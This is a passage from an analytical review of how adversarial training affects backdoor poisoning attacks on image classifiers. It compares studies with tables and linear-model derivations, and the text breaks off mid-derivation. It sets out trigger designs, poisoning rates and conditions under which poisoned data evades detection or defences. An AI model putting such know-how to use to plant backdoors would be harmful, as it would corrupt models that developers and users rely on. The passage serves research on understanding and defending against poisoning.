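Placing the sticker in a random corner of each image made little difference to the adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 95.1% under adversarial training and from 64.1% to 31.4% under ordinary training.

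The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps. On CIFAR-10, cutting the poison from 5% to 1% widened the gap between the two networks from 36 percentage points to 74. With 5% poison, the attack already succeeded 99.9% of the time on the adversarially trained network and could hardly do better, while its success on the ordinary network had plenty of room to fall. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that adversarial training helps an attacker more when there is less poison. On ImageNet, where neither network was close to 100%, the same cut narrowed the gap from about 62 points to 20. Dirty-label stickers succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training, which left almost no room for a rise.

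The ceiling also affects the results for certified training, which aims to guarantee a network's robustness. Weng and colleagues used interval bound propagation, a method that tracks the permitted range of each pixel through the network and trains on an upper bound for the loss. On MNIST, this raised the attack success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, the rate rose, from 81.8% to 100%, only after they reduced the amount of poisoned data to lower the baseline. The certified network classified 50.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 88.7% for its ordinary counterpart, so few developers would want to deploy it. Still, the MNIST result suggests that the effect isn't specific to projected gradient descent.

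The paper's supplement extends this to other forms of perturbation training. Weng and colleagues replaced the repeated steps with a single larger one, the fast gradient sign method, and the success rate rose to 44.7% on MNIST, 83.7% on CIFAR-10 and 18.8% on ImageNet. These rises were smaller than in the main experiment. When they limited the total size of the perturbation instead of the change in each pixel, the rates were 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and 54.1% on ImageNet. On MNIST, a budget of 0.15 gave a success rate of 37.7%, between the 17.2% of ordinary training and the 67.2% at a budget of 0.3. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 20 at the larger budget lowered the rate to 57.7%, so a more thorough search for perturbations does not always help the attacker.

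Weng and colleagues describe their finding as a trade-off between adversarial robustness and backdoor robustness, but some of their results fit that description badly. They tested a network with denoising layers, which filter noise out of its internal features, without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it had no robustness to perturbations, yet the sticker worked on 99.6% of images. The network's design alone can evidently make a sticker easy to learn. A regulariser that limits how fast the output can change with the input had mixed effects when used alone, lowering attack success on MNIST from 17.2% to 5.7% and raising it on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 75.6%.

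The conference's meta-reviewer for the paper by Weng and colleagues proposed a narrower claim, that robust models use different features from other models and therefore tend to learn triggers that are consistent with the class. This describes the evidence better because it doesn't imply that a model can avoid backdoors by being less robust.

### Whether the poisoned images become harder to find

Weng and colleagues also report that adversarial training defeats two methods for finding poisoned images before the final model is trained. Both methods train a preliminary network and examine its internal activations on images with the target label. Spectral signatures flags the images whose activations are furthest from the average, and activation clustering splits the images into two groups and removes the suspicious group.

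On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures did about as well at finding poisoned images as picking images from the target class at random. When 5% of the data was poisoned, 50.1% of the images the method removed were poisoned, compared with 50% of the target class. The figures were 10.6% and 10% when 1% of the data was poisoned, and 5.2% and 5% when 0.5% was. Activation clustering did no better, at 48.2%, 9.6% and 5.0%.

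Adversarial training may not be the cause of this failure. Spectral signatures reached 81.6% at the highest poison level in the comparison case, but that case used dirty-label stickers and ordinary training, so both the labels and the training method differed. Clean-label images resemble the rest of their class because they belong to it, which could hide them from either detection method even under ordinary training. Separating the two effects would require a run with clean labels and ordinary training, or one with dirty labels and adversarial training.

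In the supplement's one apparent success, activation clustering reduced the attack's success rate on ImageNet from 65.4% to 11.9%. But it removed so many clean images of the target class that the network recognised only 8% of that class, down from 38%. Weng and colleagues suspect that the attack succeeded less often simply because the network had become less likely to predict the target label.

### The robust-feature explanation

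An ordinary classifier uses anything in an image that helps predict the label, including faint patterns that people don't notice and that a small perturbation can reverse. Researchers call these patterns non-robust features, and call a feature robust if it still helps predict the label after such a perturbation.

Suppose the target label is "bird". A poisoned photograph of a bird then contains the bird's shape, some faint textures that happen to be common in bird photographs, and the sticker, all of which the network can use to predict the label. Under ordinary training, the shape and textures are usually enough, so the network relies little on the sticker. During perturbation training, the simulated attacker reverses the faint textures at each step. A network that relied on them would give the wrong answer, so the updates reduce their influence. The shape survives, and so does the sticker,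 because a change of 8 brightness levels cannot turn a white pixel black. The network still has to fit the same labels but has less evidence to use, and the sticker is now a larger part of that evidence.

Earlier experiments by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, support the idea that a trigger competes with an image's genuine content. Plain clean-label poisoning hardly worked. Even at a poisoning level of 25%, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one target class. The attacks succeeded when they made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the trigger, either with adversarial perturbations computed on a separate model or by using an image generator to move each picture slightly towards a wrong class. In both cases the images still looked correctly labelled to a person.

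Turner and colleagues directly changed the strength of the competing evidence and found that the network gave the trigger more weight. But they altered only the poisoned images, once, before training, whereas perturbation training alters every image and recalculates the alterations as the network changes. Their results make Weng and colleagues' mechanism plausible, but they don't show that it produced the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet figures.

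Weng and colleagues offer saliency maps as evidence. A saliency map shows the gradient of a network's prediction with respect to each pixel, so it highlights the pixels where a small change would affect the prediction most. For an ImageNet picture with and without the sticker, the adversarially trained network's maps followed human-recognisable features more closely than the ordinary network's maps.

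This is weak evidence for a causal claim. A reviewer of Weng and colleagues' paper objected that the explanation rested on a single example image, and asked for a more formal analysis, even if only for linear models. More maps would not establish the cause, because a map can show that the prediction is sensitive to the sticker, but not that the sticker gained influence because other features lost theirs. We would expect the same map if adversarial training had strengthened the response to the sticker for some unrelated reason.

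The blue-channel trigger is harder to explain this way. Weng and colleagues set the blue value of every pixel in a small region to zero instead of adding a sticker. They regard this trigger as non-robust, yet adversarial training raised its success rate from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet.

Much of the difficulty comes from two uses of the word "robust". Weng and colleagues call the trigger non-robust because it doesn't look like a meaningful feature to a person. In the numerical sense, a feature is robust if the permitted perturbation can't erase it. Removing the blue from a pixel with a blue value of 120 changes that value by 120 levels, and a perturbation of at most 8 levels can't undo this, so the trigger is robust in this sense wherever the original image contains enough blue. The result therefore counts against the idea that adversarially trained networks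 rely more on features that make sense to people, but leaves open the simpler idea that they keep whatever the perturbation can't erase. A linear model can express only the second idea.

### The linear case

Take a classifier with two classes, $y=+1$ for the target class and $y=-1$ for the other. It multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds the results to get a score, $w\cdot x$. The margin $y(w\cdot x)$ is positive when the classifier is right, and a larger positive margin means it is more confident.

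The simulated attacker may shift each feature by up to $\varepsilon$. To do the most damage, it moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin, which means choosing $\delta_j=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_j)$. Each shift costs $\varepsilon|w_j|$, so the worst margin is

$$\min_{|\delta_j|\leq\varepsilon} y\,\bigl(w\cdot(x+\delta)\bigr) \;=\; y\,(w\cdot x)-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1, \qquad \lVert w\rVert_1=\sum_j |w_j|.$$

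Suppose a feature has strength $s_j$, meaning that it takes the value $s_j$ on one class and $-s_j$ on the other. A positive weight $w_j$ on that feature contributes $w_j(s_j-\varepsilon)$ to this worst margin. The contribution is positive if the feature is stronger than $\varepsilon$ and negative if it is weaker, so the best weight for a weaker feature is zero.

Suppose an image of the target class contains one genuine feature of strength 0.30, fifty faint genuine features of strength 0.02 each, and a trigger of strength 1.0. The classifier gives each feature a weight of 1, or 0 if it drops the feature.

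| Contribution to the margin | Ordinary training, $\varepsilon=0$ | $\varepsilon=0.05$, faint features kept | $\varepsilon=0.05$, faint features dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong genuine feature | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fifty faint features | 1.00 | −1.50 | 0 |
| Trigger | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Total | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.20 |
| Trigger's share | 43% | – | 79% |

If the classifier kept the faint features, the simulated attacker could reverse all fifty and cause a mistake. Once the classifier drops them, the trigger's share of the evidence rises from 43% to 79%, even though its absolute contribution falls slightly.

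The change matters when the real attacker pastes the trigger on an image of the other class. The genuine features now count against the target label. Under ordinary training the score is

$$-0.30-1.00+1.00=-0.30,$$

so the classifier gives the correct label and the attack fails. After adversarial training the faint features no longer oppose the trigger, and the score is

$$-0.30+1.00=+0.70.$$

The attack succeeds, with the same trigger and the same weight on it as before.

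The term $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ penalises large weights, much like the regularisation that made triggers harder to learn in Cinà and colleagues' experiments. It can still strengthen a trigger relative to other features, because the penalty applies to every feature and a trigger that is strong enough keeps its weight when the others lose theirs. A trigger fainter than the budget $\varepsilon$ would lose its weight along with the textures.

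The example does simplify one thing in the trigger's favour. It considers a single poisoned image, whereas most training images have no trigger. On those images a weight on the trigger brings no benefit, and it still costs $\varepsilon$, because the simulated attacker can add a faint trace of the trigger. If a share $p$ of all images carries the trigger, the average effect of giving it a weight of 1 is

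$$p(1-\varepsilon)-(1-p)\varepsilon=p-\varepsilon.$$

A classifier that maximized only the average margin would therefore drop the trigger whenever $p$ was smaller than $\varepsilon$. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 1% poison and a budget of 8 levels out of 255, or about 0.03, so such a classifier would have dropped the sticker. The network instead learned the sticker well enough for the attack to succeed on 88.9% of images.

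One possible reason is that, as Turner and colleagues point out, the usual loss functions give more weight to images that a model gets wrong. Poisoned images become harder to classify when the faint features stop helping, and using the trigger quickly reduces the loss on them. Clean images that the network already classifies confidently have little influence on training. The network could therefore learn to give even a rare trigger more weight, but neither experiment tested this.

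### When a strong feature survives in theory and in practice

Two other linear analyses reach similar conditions by different routes. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied a model that predicts a number from "core" features, which determine the answer, and "spurious" ones, which merely correlate with them. For normally distributed data and a limit of $\varepsilon$ on each feature, they proved that the adversarial loss equals

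$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma^2+\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the ordinary mean squared error. The same penalty on the weights appears again.

In a calculation of the best weights for an example with two core and three spurious features, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each feature increased the weight on the spurious features only if they had a larger scale than the core ones. A sticker easily meets that condition. When the simulated attacker instead had a total budget to divide among the features, the model came to rely on the spurious features whatever their scale, because using them forced the attacker to spread its changes across more features.

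Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty adversarially trained image models and found that they relied more than ordinary models on the background of a picture, which no attacker had planted. This suggests that perturbation training can shift a network towards many kinds of large, easily visible clues, which would include a sticker. Reliance on backgrounds rose more in models trained with a total budget than in those trained with a limit on each pixel. Weng and colleagues' stickers did not follow this pattern on ImageNet, where they succeeded 54.1% of the time under a total budget and 65.4% under a limit on each pixel, although the two kinds of budget are hard to compare.

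Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, studied what happens when an attacker deliberately strengthens weak features. Their data contain one feature of average strength 1 and many of strength $\eta$, where $\eta$ is much smaller than 1. On clean data, adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature. The attacker then shifts every feature in the training set by $\varepsilon$ towards the correct label, which raises the strength of the weak ones to $\eta+\varepsilon$. Adversarial training with a budget of $\varepsilon$ subtracts only $\varepsilon$ and leaves $\eta$, and the classifier relies on the weak features exactly as an ordinarily trained one would. Tao and colleagues prove that removing them requires a budget of $\eta+\varepsilon$.

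This attack damages a model's robustness without using a trigger, and the attacker alters the whole training set. It still shows that whether a feature survives adversarial training depends on its strength in the training data, which an attacker may control. In the invented example, a budget of 0.30 would erase the strong genuine feature, but erasing the trigger would require a budget of 1.0.

However, a stronger trigger in the training data can make the attack less successful. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses regularised linear models that are attacked after training with a trigger of fixed strength, such as a sticker of a given size. It shows that as the training trigger gets stronger, the attack success rate rises, peaks and then declines. Very strong triggers make the poisoned images easy to classify, which can reduce their influence on the weights. The trigger must therefore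 be strong enough to survive the perturbation, but making it much stronger than that may not help the attacker further.

### Robust feature or memorised trigger

Weng and colleagues refer to robust features throughout. The idea that adversarial training makes a network memorise the trigger comes from Gao and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that the earlier work had found adversarial training would "strengthen the trigger memorization". They used the phrase to summarise the result and did not test memorisation as an explanation.

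Memorising individual poisoned images cannot explain the rise in attack success, because Weng and colleagues measured success on new images. If memorising means learning a rule about the sticker, as it does in the term "memorisation capacity", it is compatible with the robust-feature explanation. The network learns the rule, and the rule has more effect because the network has lost competing features.

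Memorisation is a rival explanation only if it means that adversarial training strengthens the network's response to the trigger regardless of what happens to other features. This might happen if adversarial training led the network to build a separate pathway for the trigger, or to use capacity that ordinary training left unused.

The supplement's experiments on capacity bear on the second possibility. Weng and colleagues doubled the number of filters in each layer, which makes a network wider:

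| Dataset | Width | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | doubled | 52.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | original | 3.9% | 65.4% |
| ImageNet | doubled | 16.8% | 68.5% |

They conclude that capacity does not seem to affect the trade-off. The figures show that the effect persists in wider networks, but they are a weak test of memorisation. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks already scored at the maximum. Under ordinary training, the wider network learned the sticker less well on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet, but the supplement gives only one figure for each setting, so these differences may just be variation between runs. And if the original network already had room for one trigger, doubling its width would probably not change much. Testing networks narrow enough to make robust training difficult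 would be more informative.

Better evidence that adversarial training can create a trigger-like pathway comes from a different failure. When training uses a single perturbation step, the network sometimes loses all its robustness to stronger perturbations while remaining accurate on the kind it trained on. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, reproduced this on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16. The final network classified 76.6% of images correctly under the single-step attack and none under a ten-step one.

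Zhao and colleagues argue that the perturbations had become triggers, because they carried a pattern for each class that the network learned to recognize. When they added a training term that discouraged perturbations from resembling the average for their class, the collapse did not occur, and the network kept 34.0% accuracy under the ten-step attack. So robust training can give a network a new shortcut even without an attacker. It is less clear that this happened in Weng and colleagues' main experiment, which used five or ten steps, and their single-step runs produced smaller rises in attack success.

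A researcher could separate the explanations by measuring the response to the trigger alone. In the invented example, adversarial training leaves the trigger's weight at 1 and changes only what opposes it. If the robust-feature explanation is sufficient, the ratio of the trigger's effect on the score to that of a strong genuine feature should stay roughly constant. It should rise if adversarial training also increases the trigger's weight.

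Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) describe a method in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that could show whether adversarial training strengthens the trigger's internal signal or weakens the signals against it. They gave a backdoored network the same images with and without the trigger and averaged the difference in its internal activations to get a direction that represents the trigger. Removing this direction from the weights of 33 networks cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. This is causal evidence, which saliency maps cannot provide. The same method could be used to compare an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, both trained on the same poisoned data. It may need some adaptation, because Karayalçin and colleagues studied dirty-label backdoors in transformers, while Weng and colleagues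 used clean labels and convolutional networks.

Karayalçin and colleagues also describe triggers as a special case of non-robust features, but they use the term for any superficial correlation in the training data. Their description need not contradict Weng and colleagues, since a sticker can be superficial and still survive a perturbation of 8 levels.

Another test would remove the faint features without adversarial training, for example by training normally on images edited so that those features no longer predict the label. If attack success rose as much as it does under adversarial training, the loss of competing evidence would be enough to explain the effect. It would also help to vary the trigger's strength relative to the perturbation budget. If the robust-feature explanation is right, the trigger should stop gaining weight once the permitted perturbations can damage it. Consistent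 with this, Gao and colleagues found that attack success falls again when the budget is large enough.

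## When adversarial training on poisoned data stops the backdoor

The perturbations in Weng and colleagues' main experiments changed each pixel's brightness slightly, which hardly damages a sticker. Other perturbations can work better. Gao and colleagues found combinations that stopped nearly every backdoor they tried, though they also reduced accuracy considerably. Manoj and Blum stopped a backdoor on the MNIST digits, where Weng and colleagues had seen one grow stronger. Jonas Geiping and colleagues also tried adversarial training against poisoned data in 2021, but Gao and colleagues call the protection it gave unsatisfactory.

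### Four triggers and a reversal at the largest budget

Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They used four attacks, with these settings on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Trigger | Labels | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3×3 checkerboard patch | true | 0.5% |
| Label-consistent | patches in the four corners, on images made harder to classify | true | 0.5% |
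| Blended | semi-transparent Hello Kitty picture over the whole image | false | 5% |
| WaNet | smooth warping of the whole image | false | 5% |

They also compared four perturbation sets. One limits the change to each pixel's value, and another limits the total change across all pixels. Spatial perturbations keep the pixel values but move the pixels slightly. Perceptual perturbations may change anything if a neural network used as a proxy for human vision still responds to the image in much the same way.

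When adversarial training limited how much each pixel could change, the two patch attacks succeeded more often as the limit rose to 12/255, in line with Weng and colleagues' finding. At 12/255, the checkerboard attack worked on 100% of images and clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255, the attack's success rate dropped to nearly zero and clean accuracy was about 70%.

Weng and colleagues did vary the per-pixel budget in their supplement, so Gao and colleagues are not quite fair in calling the earlier finding incomplete for ignoring it. At 16/255, Weng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sticker still worked on 100% of images, in a network with 62.8% clean accuracy, and their ImageNet sticker on 70.2%. A budget of 16/255 therefore does not reliably stop a sticker. Gao and colleagues tried no larger per-pixel budget, so they have no further result to confirm the fall they saw in the backdoor's success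 rate.

The amount of poison may explain the disagreement. Weng and colleagues put the sticker on half of the target class. If Gao and colleagues' 0.5% is a share of the whole dataset, they put theirs on only 5% of that class. The studies also used different networks, and nobody has varied one factor while holding the other fixed.

The fall at 16/255 came earlier than the simple linear account predicts. In that account, a feature keeps its weight until the budget exceeds its strength. Suppose a trigger turns a mid-grey pixel white, raising its brightness from 128 to 255. With a budget of 16, the simulated attacker can darken the white pixel to 239 or brighten the grey one to 144, and those values are still 95 levels apart. It would need a budget of about 64 to make the two pixels indistinguishable.

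Something must therefore weaken the trigger before the perturbations can erase it. One possibility is that relying on the trigger hurts the model on clean images, because the simulated attacker can add traces of the trigger to them. This harm grows with the budget, so the model should stop relying on a rare trigger at a smaller budget than a common one. The two sets of CIFAR-10 results suggest this pattern, but the reasoning doesn't explain why the change came between 12/255 and 16/255.

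Experiments on backdoored networks give some support to this idea. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) perturbed images to make such networks misclassify them, without aiming for any particular wrong label. One backdoored CIFAR-10 network assigned more than 40% of the perturbed images to the backdoor's target class, while a clean network's mistakes were spread almost evenly over the classes. The perturbed images also produced internal features much like those of images with the trigger.

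For a linear classifier, Niu and colleagues prove that part of the perturbation must point in the trigger's direction. Their lower bound on that part approaches 38% of the perturbation's length as the number of poisoned images grows. This is weaker than their claim that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger, but a random perturbation of a CIFAR image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, would typically have only about 2% of its length in the trigger's direction.

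If perturbation training also produces trigger-like changes, the network sees them on clean images with correct labels, which contradicts the backdoor. But Niu and colleagues perturbed networks that already had a backdoor, and they state that adversarial training does not protect a network whose original training data are poisoned. Their results therefore make this explanation plausible but do not establish it for Gao and colleagues' experiment.

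### Moving pixels instead of changing their brightness

Spatial perturbations stopped the checkerboard at a much lower cost. Gao and colleagues also trained networks with random perturbations, to see whether the adversarial search was necessary:

| Trigger | Perturbation during training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | none | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Checkerboard | spatial, adversarial (0.025) | 84.2% | 3.0% |
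| Checkerboard | spatial, random (0.10) | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Checkerboard | spatial, random (0.15) | 80.5% | 9.9% |
| Hello Kitty | none | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Hello Kitty | per-pixel, adversarial (4/255) | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Hello Kitty | per-pixel, random (0.10) | 86.9% | 56.9% |
| Hello Kitty | per-pixel, random (0.15) | 83.3% | 23.4% |

At about 84% clean accuracy, the checkerboard patch succeeded 45.0% of the time after training with random movements and 3.0% of the time after training with adversarial ones. Stronger random movements reduced the rate to 9.9% but lowered accuracy by another three percentage points. Much of the protection against this patch therefore seems to come from moving the pixels at all, and the adversarial search provides it with less damage to accuracy. The search made more difference against the Hello Kitty picture.

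Gao and colleagues suggest that spatial perturbations work because they distort the patch. A budget of 0.025 probably means a movement of less than one pixel in an image 32 pixels wide, but this can be enough for a checkerboard. Take neighbouring pixels of brightness 255 and 0 and shift the pattern by 0.4 of a pixel. Each new pixel is a mixture of two old ones:

$$0.6\times255+0.4\times0=153,\qquad 0.6\times0+0.4\times255=102.$$

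The contrast between them falls from 255 to 51. A per-pixel budget of 16 could only reduce it to 223.

The same shift would leave the inside of a large, solid sticker unchanged, because each pixel there would mix with others of the same colour. The BadNets patches in these experiments were at most 3×3 pixels, so they are weak evidence about a trigger like the yellow square on a stop sign, which might need a perturbation that covers or recolours it.

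### Triggers that cover the whole image

The pattern reversed for the Hello Kitty picture. Per-pixel perturbations of 4/255 cut its success rate to 4.6%, but spatial perturbations only cut it to about 80%. Blending with strength $\alpha$ turns a pixel value $x$ into $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha t$, where $t$ is the trigger's value at that point. With $\alpha=0.1$, a pixel of 120 under a trigger pixel of 160 becomes 124, and a perturbation budget of 4 can undo that change. Spatial perturbations shift the image by only a fraction of a pixel, which hardly alters a picture of that size. Per-pixel, spatial and perceptual perturbations all weakened WaNet's warping.

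This comparison does not separate the effect of the trigger's shape from that of the label type, because the two patch attacks used true labels and the two whole-image attacks used false ones. In a later comparison, Gao and colleagues found that training with only per-pixel perturbations was still ineffective against the checkerboard patch. They appear to have used false labels for the checkerboard in that comparison. If so, false labels alone are not enough for perturbation training to stop a patch attack.

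A developer doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined per-pixel perturbations of 2/255 with spatial perturbations of 0.025. For this test, they mislabeled the BadNets images and, on CIFAR-10, raised the poisoned share for both patch attacks to 1%.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, combined | CIFAR-100, no defence | CIFAR-100, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
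| 3×3 checkerboard | 100.0% | 2.6% | 99.7% | 1.6% |
| 2×2 checkerboard | 100.0% | 1.8% | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| 2×2 random patch | 98.5% | 1.4% | 96.5% | 0.5% |
| Label-consistent | 88.6% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Blended, Hello Kitty | 98.5% | 3.7% | 94.5% | 6.7% |
| Blended, random pattern | 100.0% | 5.5% | 99.9% | 22.9% |
| WaNet | 95.0% | 1.8% | 96.0% | 5.9% |
| Average attack success | 97.2% | 2.4% | 97.9% | 5.5% |
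| Average clean accuracy | 94.4% | 81.6% | 75.9% | 56.2% |

The backdoors almost disappeared on CIFAR-10, but the network's error rate on clean images more than tripled, from 5.6% to 18.4%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Neural attention distillation, which repairs a trained network using some clean data, left attacks with an average success rate of 7.8% on CIFAR-10 and kept accuracy at 88.2%. A developer who has trustworthy clean data might reasonably prefer distillation. The combined method needs no clean data, and it stopped attacks much more reliably on CIFAR-100, where their success rate was 5.5%, compared with 20.8% after distillation.

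Spatial perturbations were essential for stopping the patch attacks. Combining them with perturbations limited in total change, or with perceptual perturbations, worked about as well, but combining per-pixel and perceptual perturbations did not stop either patch attack.

Gao and colleagues also designed an attack for someone who knows that the developer uses adversarial training. The attacker adds small, optimised changes to 1% of the training images to make the finished network respond to a separate trigger. Against adversarial training with a per-pixel budget of 8/255, the attack never succeeded on more than 2.8% of images. This is weak evidence about how determined attackers would fare, because they could do far better with a simpler method. Weng and colleagues' plain sticker succeeded 99.9% of the time under training with the same budget. Even against ordinary training, the optimised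 attack succeeded at most 48.7% of the time.

### Why the perturbations have to reach the trigger

Suppose the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ includes the change made by adding the trigger. For a clean image $x$ with its true label $y$,

$$L(\theta,\mathrm{patch}(x),y)\;\leq\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

because the image with the trigger is one of the alterations over which the maximum is taken. If training makes the right-hand side small, the network must also classify the image correctly with the trigger on it. This holds whatever labels the attacker gave the poisoned images. If the trigger lies outside $\mathcal{S}$, the inequality may fail, and low loss on perturbed images guarantees nothing about the trigger.

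Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove a related result for attackers who alter correctly labelled training images in order to ruin a model's accuracy. For any classifier $f$, they show that

$$R_{\mathrm{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D})\;\leq\;R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal{D}}),$$

where $R_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the average loss on the original data $\mathcal{D}$ and $R_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the average worst-case loss on the altered data $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$. The original image must lie within the defender's budget of the altered one, so the search for the worst case covers it. If the defender's budget is smaller than the attacker's, the guarantee disappears. If it is larger, the guarantee holds but the bound may be loose. The theorem concerns accuracy on clean images, so it does not rule out a response to a trigger.

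A trigger can be plainly visible as long as people still recognise the image, so covering every possible trigger would take a very large perturbation set. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, give this as a reason why robustness to small perturbations does not effectively remove backdoors. They also found a patch of about 22×22 pixels that made a normally trained ImageNet network with no planted backdoor assign 93.8% of validation images to one class.

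### A faint trigger on handwritten digits

Manoj and Blum tested adversarial training with perturbations large enough to add the trigger to a clean image or erase it from a poisoned one. The trigger was an "X" in the top-left corner of MNIST images, which changed pixels by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave the images with the "X" a false label, then adversarially trained a small convolutional network, allowing perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel.

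They obtained the following results with the digit 0 as the target. "Robust error" is the share of images that the network misclassifies after a search for the worst permitted perturbation.

| Poisoned share of training data | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
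| Training error, adversarial training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Robust training error, adversarial training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |
| Robust test error, adversarial training | 9% | 9% | 11% | 10% | 19% |

Manoj and Blum repeated the trial with each of the ten digits as the target. After adversarial training, attack success was at most 2% when up to 20% of the data was poisoned, and between 3% and 6% when 30% was poisoned.

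At each poisoning level, the training error was two or three percentage points above the percentage of training images that were poisoned. This suggests that the network avoided the backdoor by not learning the false labels and that it made only a few mistakes on clean images.

A simple calculation shows why that was the better choice. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training images is poisoned, a tenth of the clean images belong to the target class, and the network otherwise classifies perfectly. If it ignores the trigger, it misclassifies the falsely labelled images and nothing else, for a robust error of $\alpha$. If it obeys the trigger, the simulated attacker can add the trigger to every clean image of the other nine digits and cause an error on each. The attacker can also erase the trigger from every poisoned image, so that the network no longer gives the false label. The total is

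$$0.9(1-\alpha)+\alpha.$$

With 5% poison, obeying the trigger gives a robust error of 90.5%, compared with 5% for ignoring it. The calculation changes when the perturbations can't reach the trigger, and it also depends on the labels:

| Labels on poisoned images | Network's response | Robust error, trigger within reach | Robust error, trigger out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | ignores the trigger | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
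| False | obeys the trigger | $0.9(1-\alpha)+\alpha$ | 0 |
| True | ignores the trigger | 0 | 0 |
| True | obeys the trigger | 0.9 | 0 |

No network can fit both a false label on a triggered image and the correct label on a clean one if the perturbations can turn one image into the other. True labels cause no such conflict, because a network that ignores the trigger can still fit all the data. If the perturbations cannot add or remove the trigger, learning the backdoor helps a network fit false labels, but it can fit true labels with or without the backdoor. Real networks make mistakes, however, and may use the trigger to classify poisoned images whose genuine features are not enough.

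### Two opposite results on the same digits

Weng and colleagues' sticker worked on 67.2% of MNIST images after adversarial training. They used the same per-pixel budget as Manoj and Blum, so the budget alone cannot explain the difference between their results.

How much the trigger changes each pixel probably matters more than the trigger's area. A white sticker on MNIST's black background changes a pixel by 1.0, more than three times the budget, while the "X" changed it by no more than 0.3. Area is not a convincing explanation because even Weng and colleagues' single-pixel sticker succeeded on more than half of the MNIST images.

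The labels also differed. Weng and colleagues used true labels, so their data contained no contradiction for training to resolve. But a false label contradicts the clean data only if the perturbations can reach the trigger, and Gao and colleagues' checkerboard seems to have survived per-pixel training despite its false labels. The best explanation is therefore that the perturbations could reach the "X" but not the sticker. The false labels explain the rise in training error, but they may have had little to do with stopping the backdoor.

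Manoj and Blum's thorough search, which used 40 small steps and ten restarts, may also have contributed. But the sticker still worked on more than half of the images when Weng and colleagues doubled their steps to 20.

None of these trials clearly tests a faint trigger with true labels, which adversarial training should stop according to the calculation. The closest case may be Weng and colleagues' watermark trigger, designed to be less noticeable than the sticker. Its success rate on MNIST rose from 17.7% to 84.9%. This would be strong evidence against the explanation if the watermark changed each pixel by less than 0.3, but they do not give its strength. Training one network design on faint and bright versions of the same trigger, each with true and with false labels, could settle the question.

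### Training error as a warning

The errors that false labels cause can alert a developer to the poison. Manoj and Blum define the robust loss of a classifier $h$ on a training set $S$ as

$$\mathcal{L}(h,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\max_{\mathrm{patch}\in\mathcal{F}}\mathbf{1}\{h(\mathrm{patch}(x))\neq y\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains all the patches the attacker might use, including one that changes nothing. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise, so an image counts as an error if any patch in $\mathcal{F}$ fools the classifier. The paper proves that a developer who can minimise this loss on enough data will, with high probability, either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or have grounds to reject the training set as corrupted.

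Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 2% and a tenth of the data is poisoned. The loss on the clean images would then be at most $0.02/0.9$, or about 2.2%, even if every error fell on them. The classifier would resist every permitted patch on nearly all the clean training images and, with enough data, on new images too. If the lowest achievable loss is much higher than the developer expected from clean data, something may be wrong with the training set.

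The MNIST figures follow this pattern closely. Without poison, the robust training error was 9%. If the network misclassified every poisoned image and 9% of the rest, the error should be

$$\alpha+0.09(1-\alpha),$$

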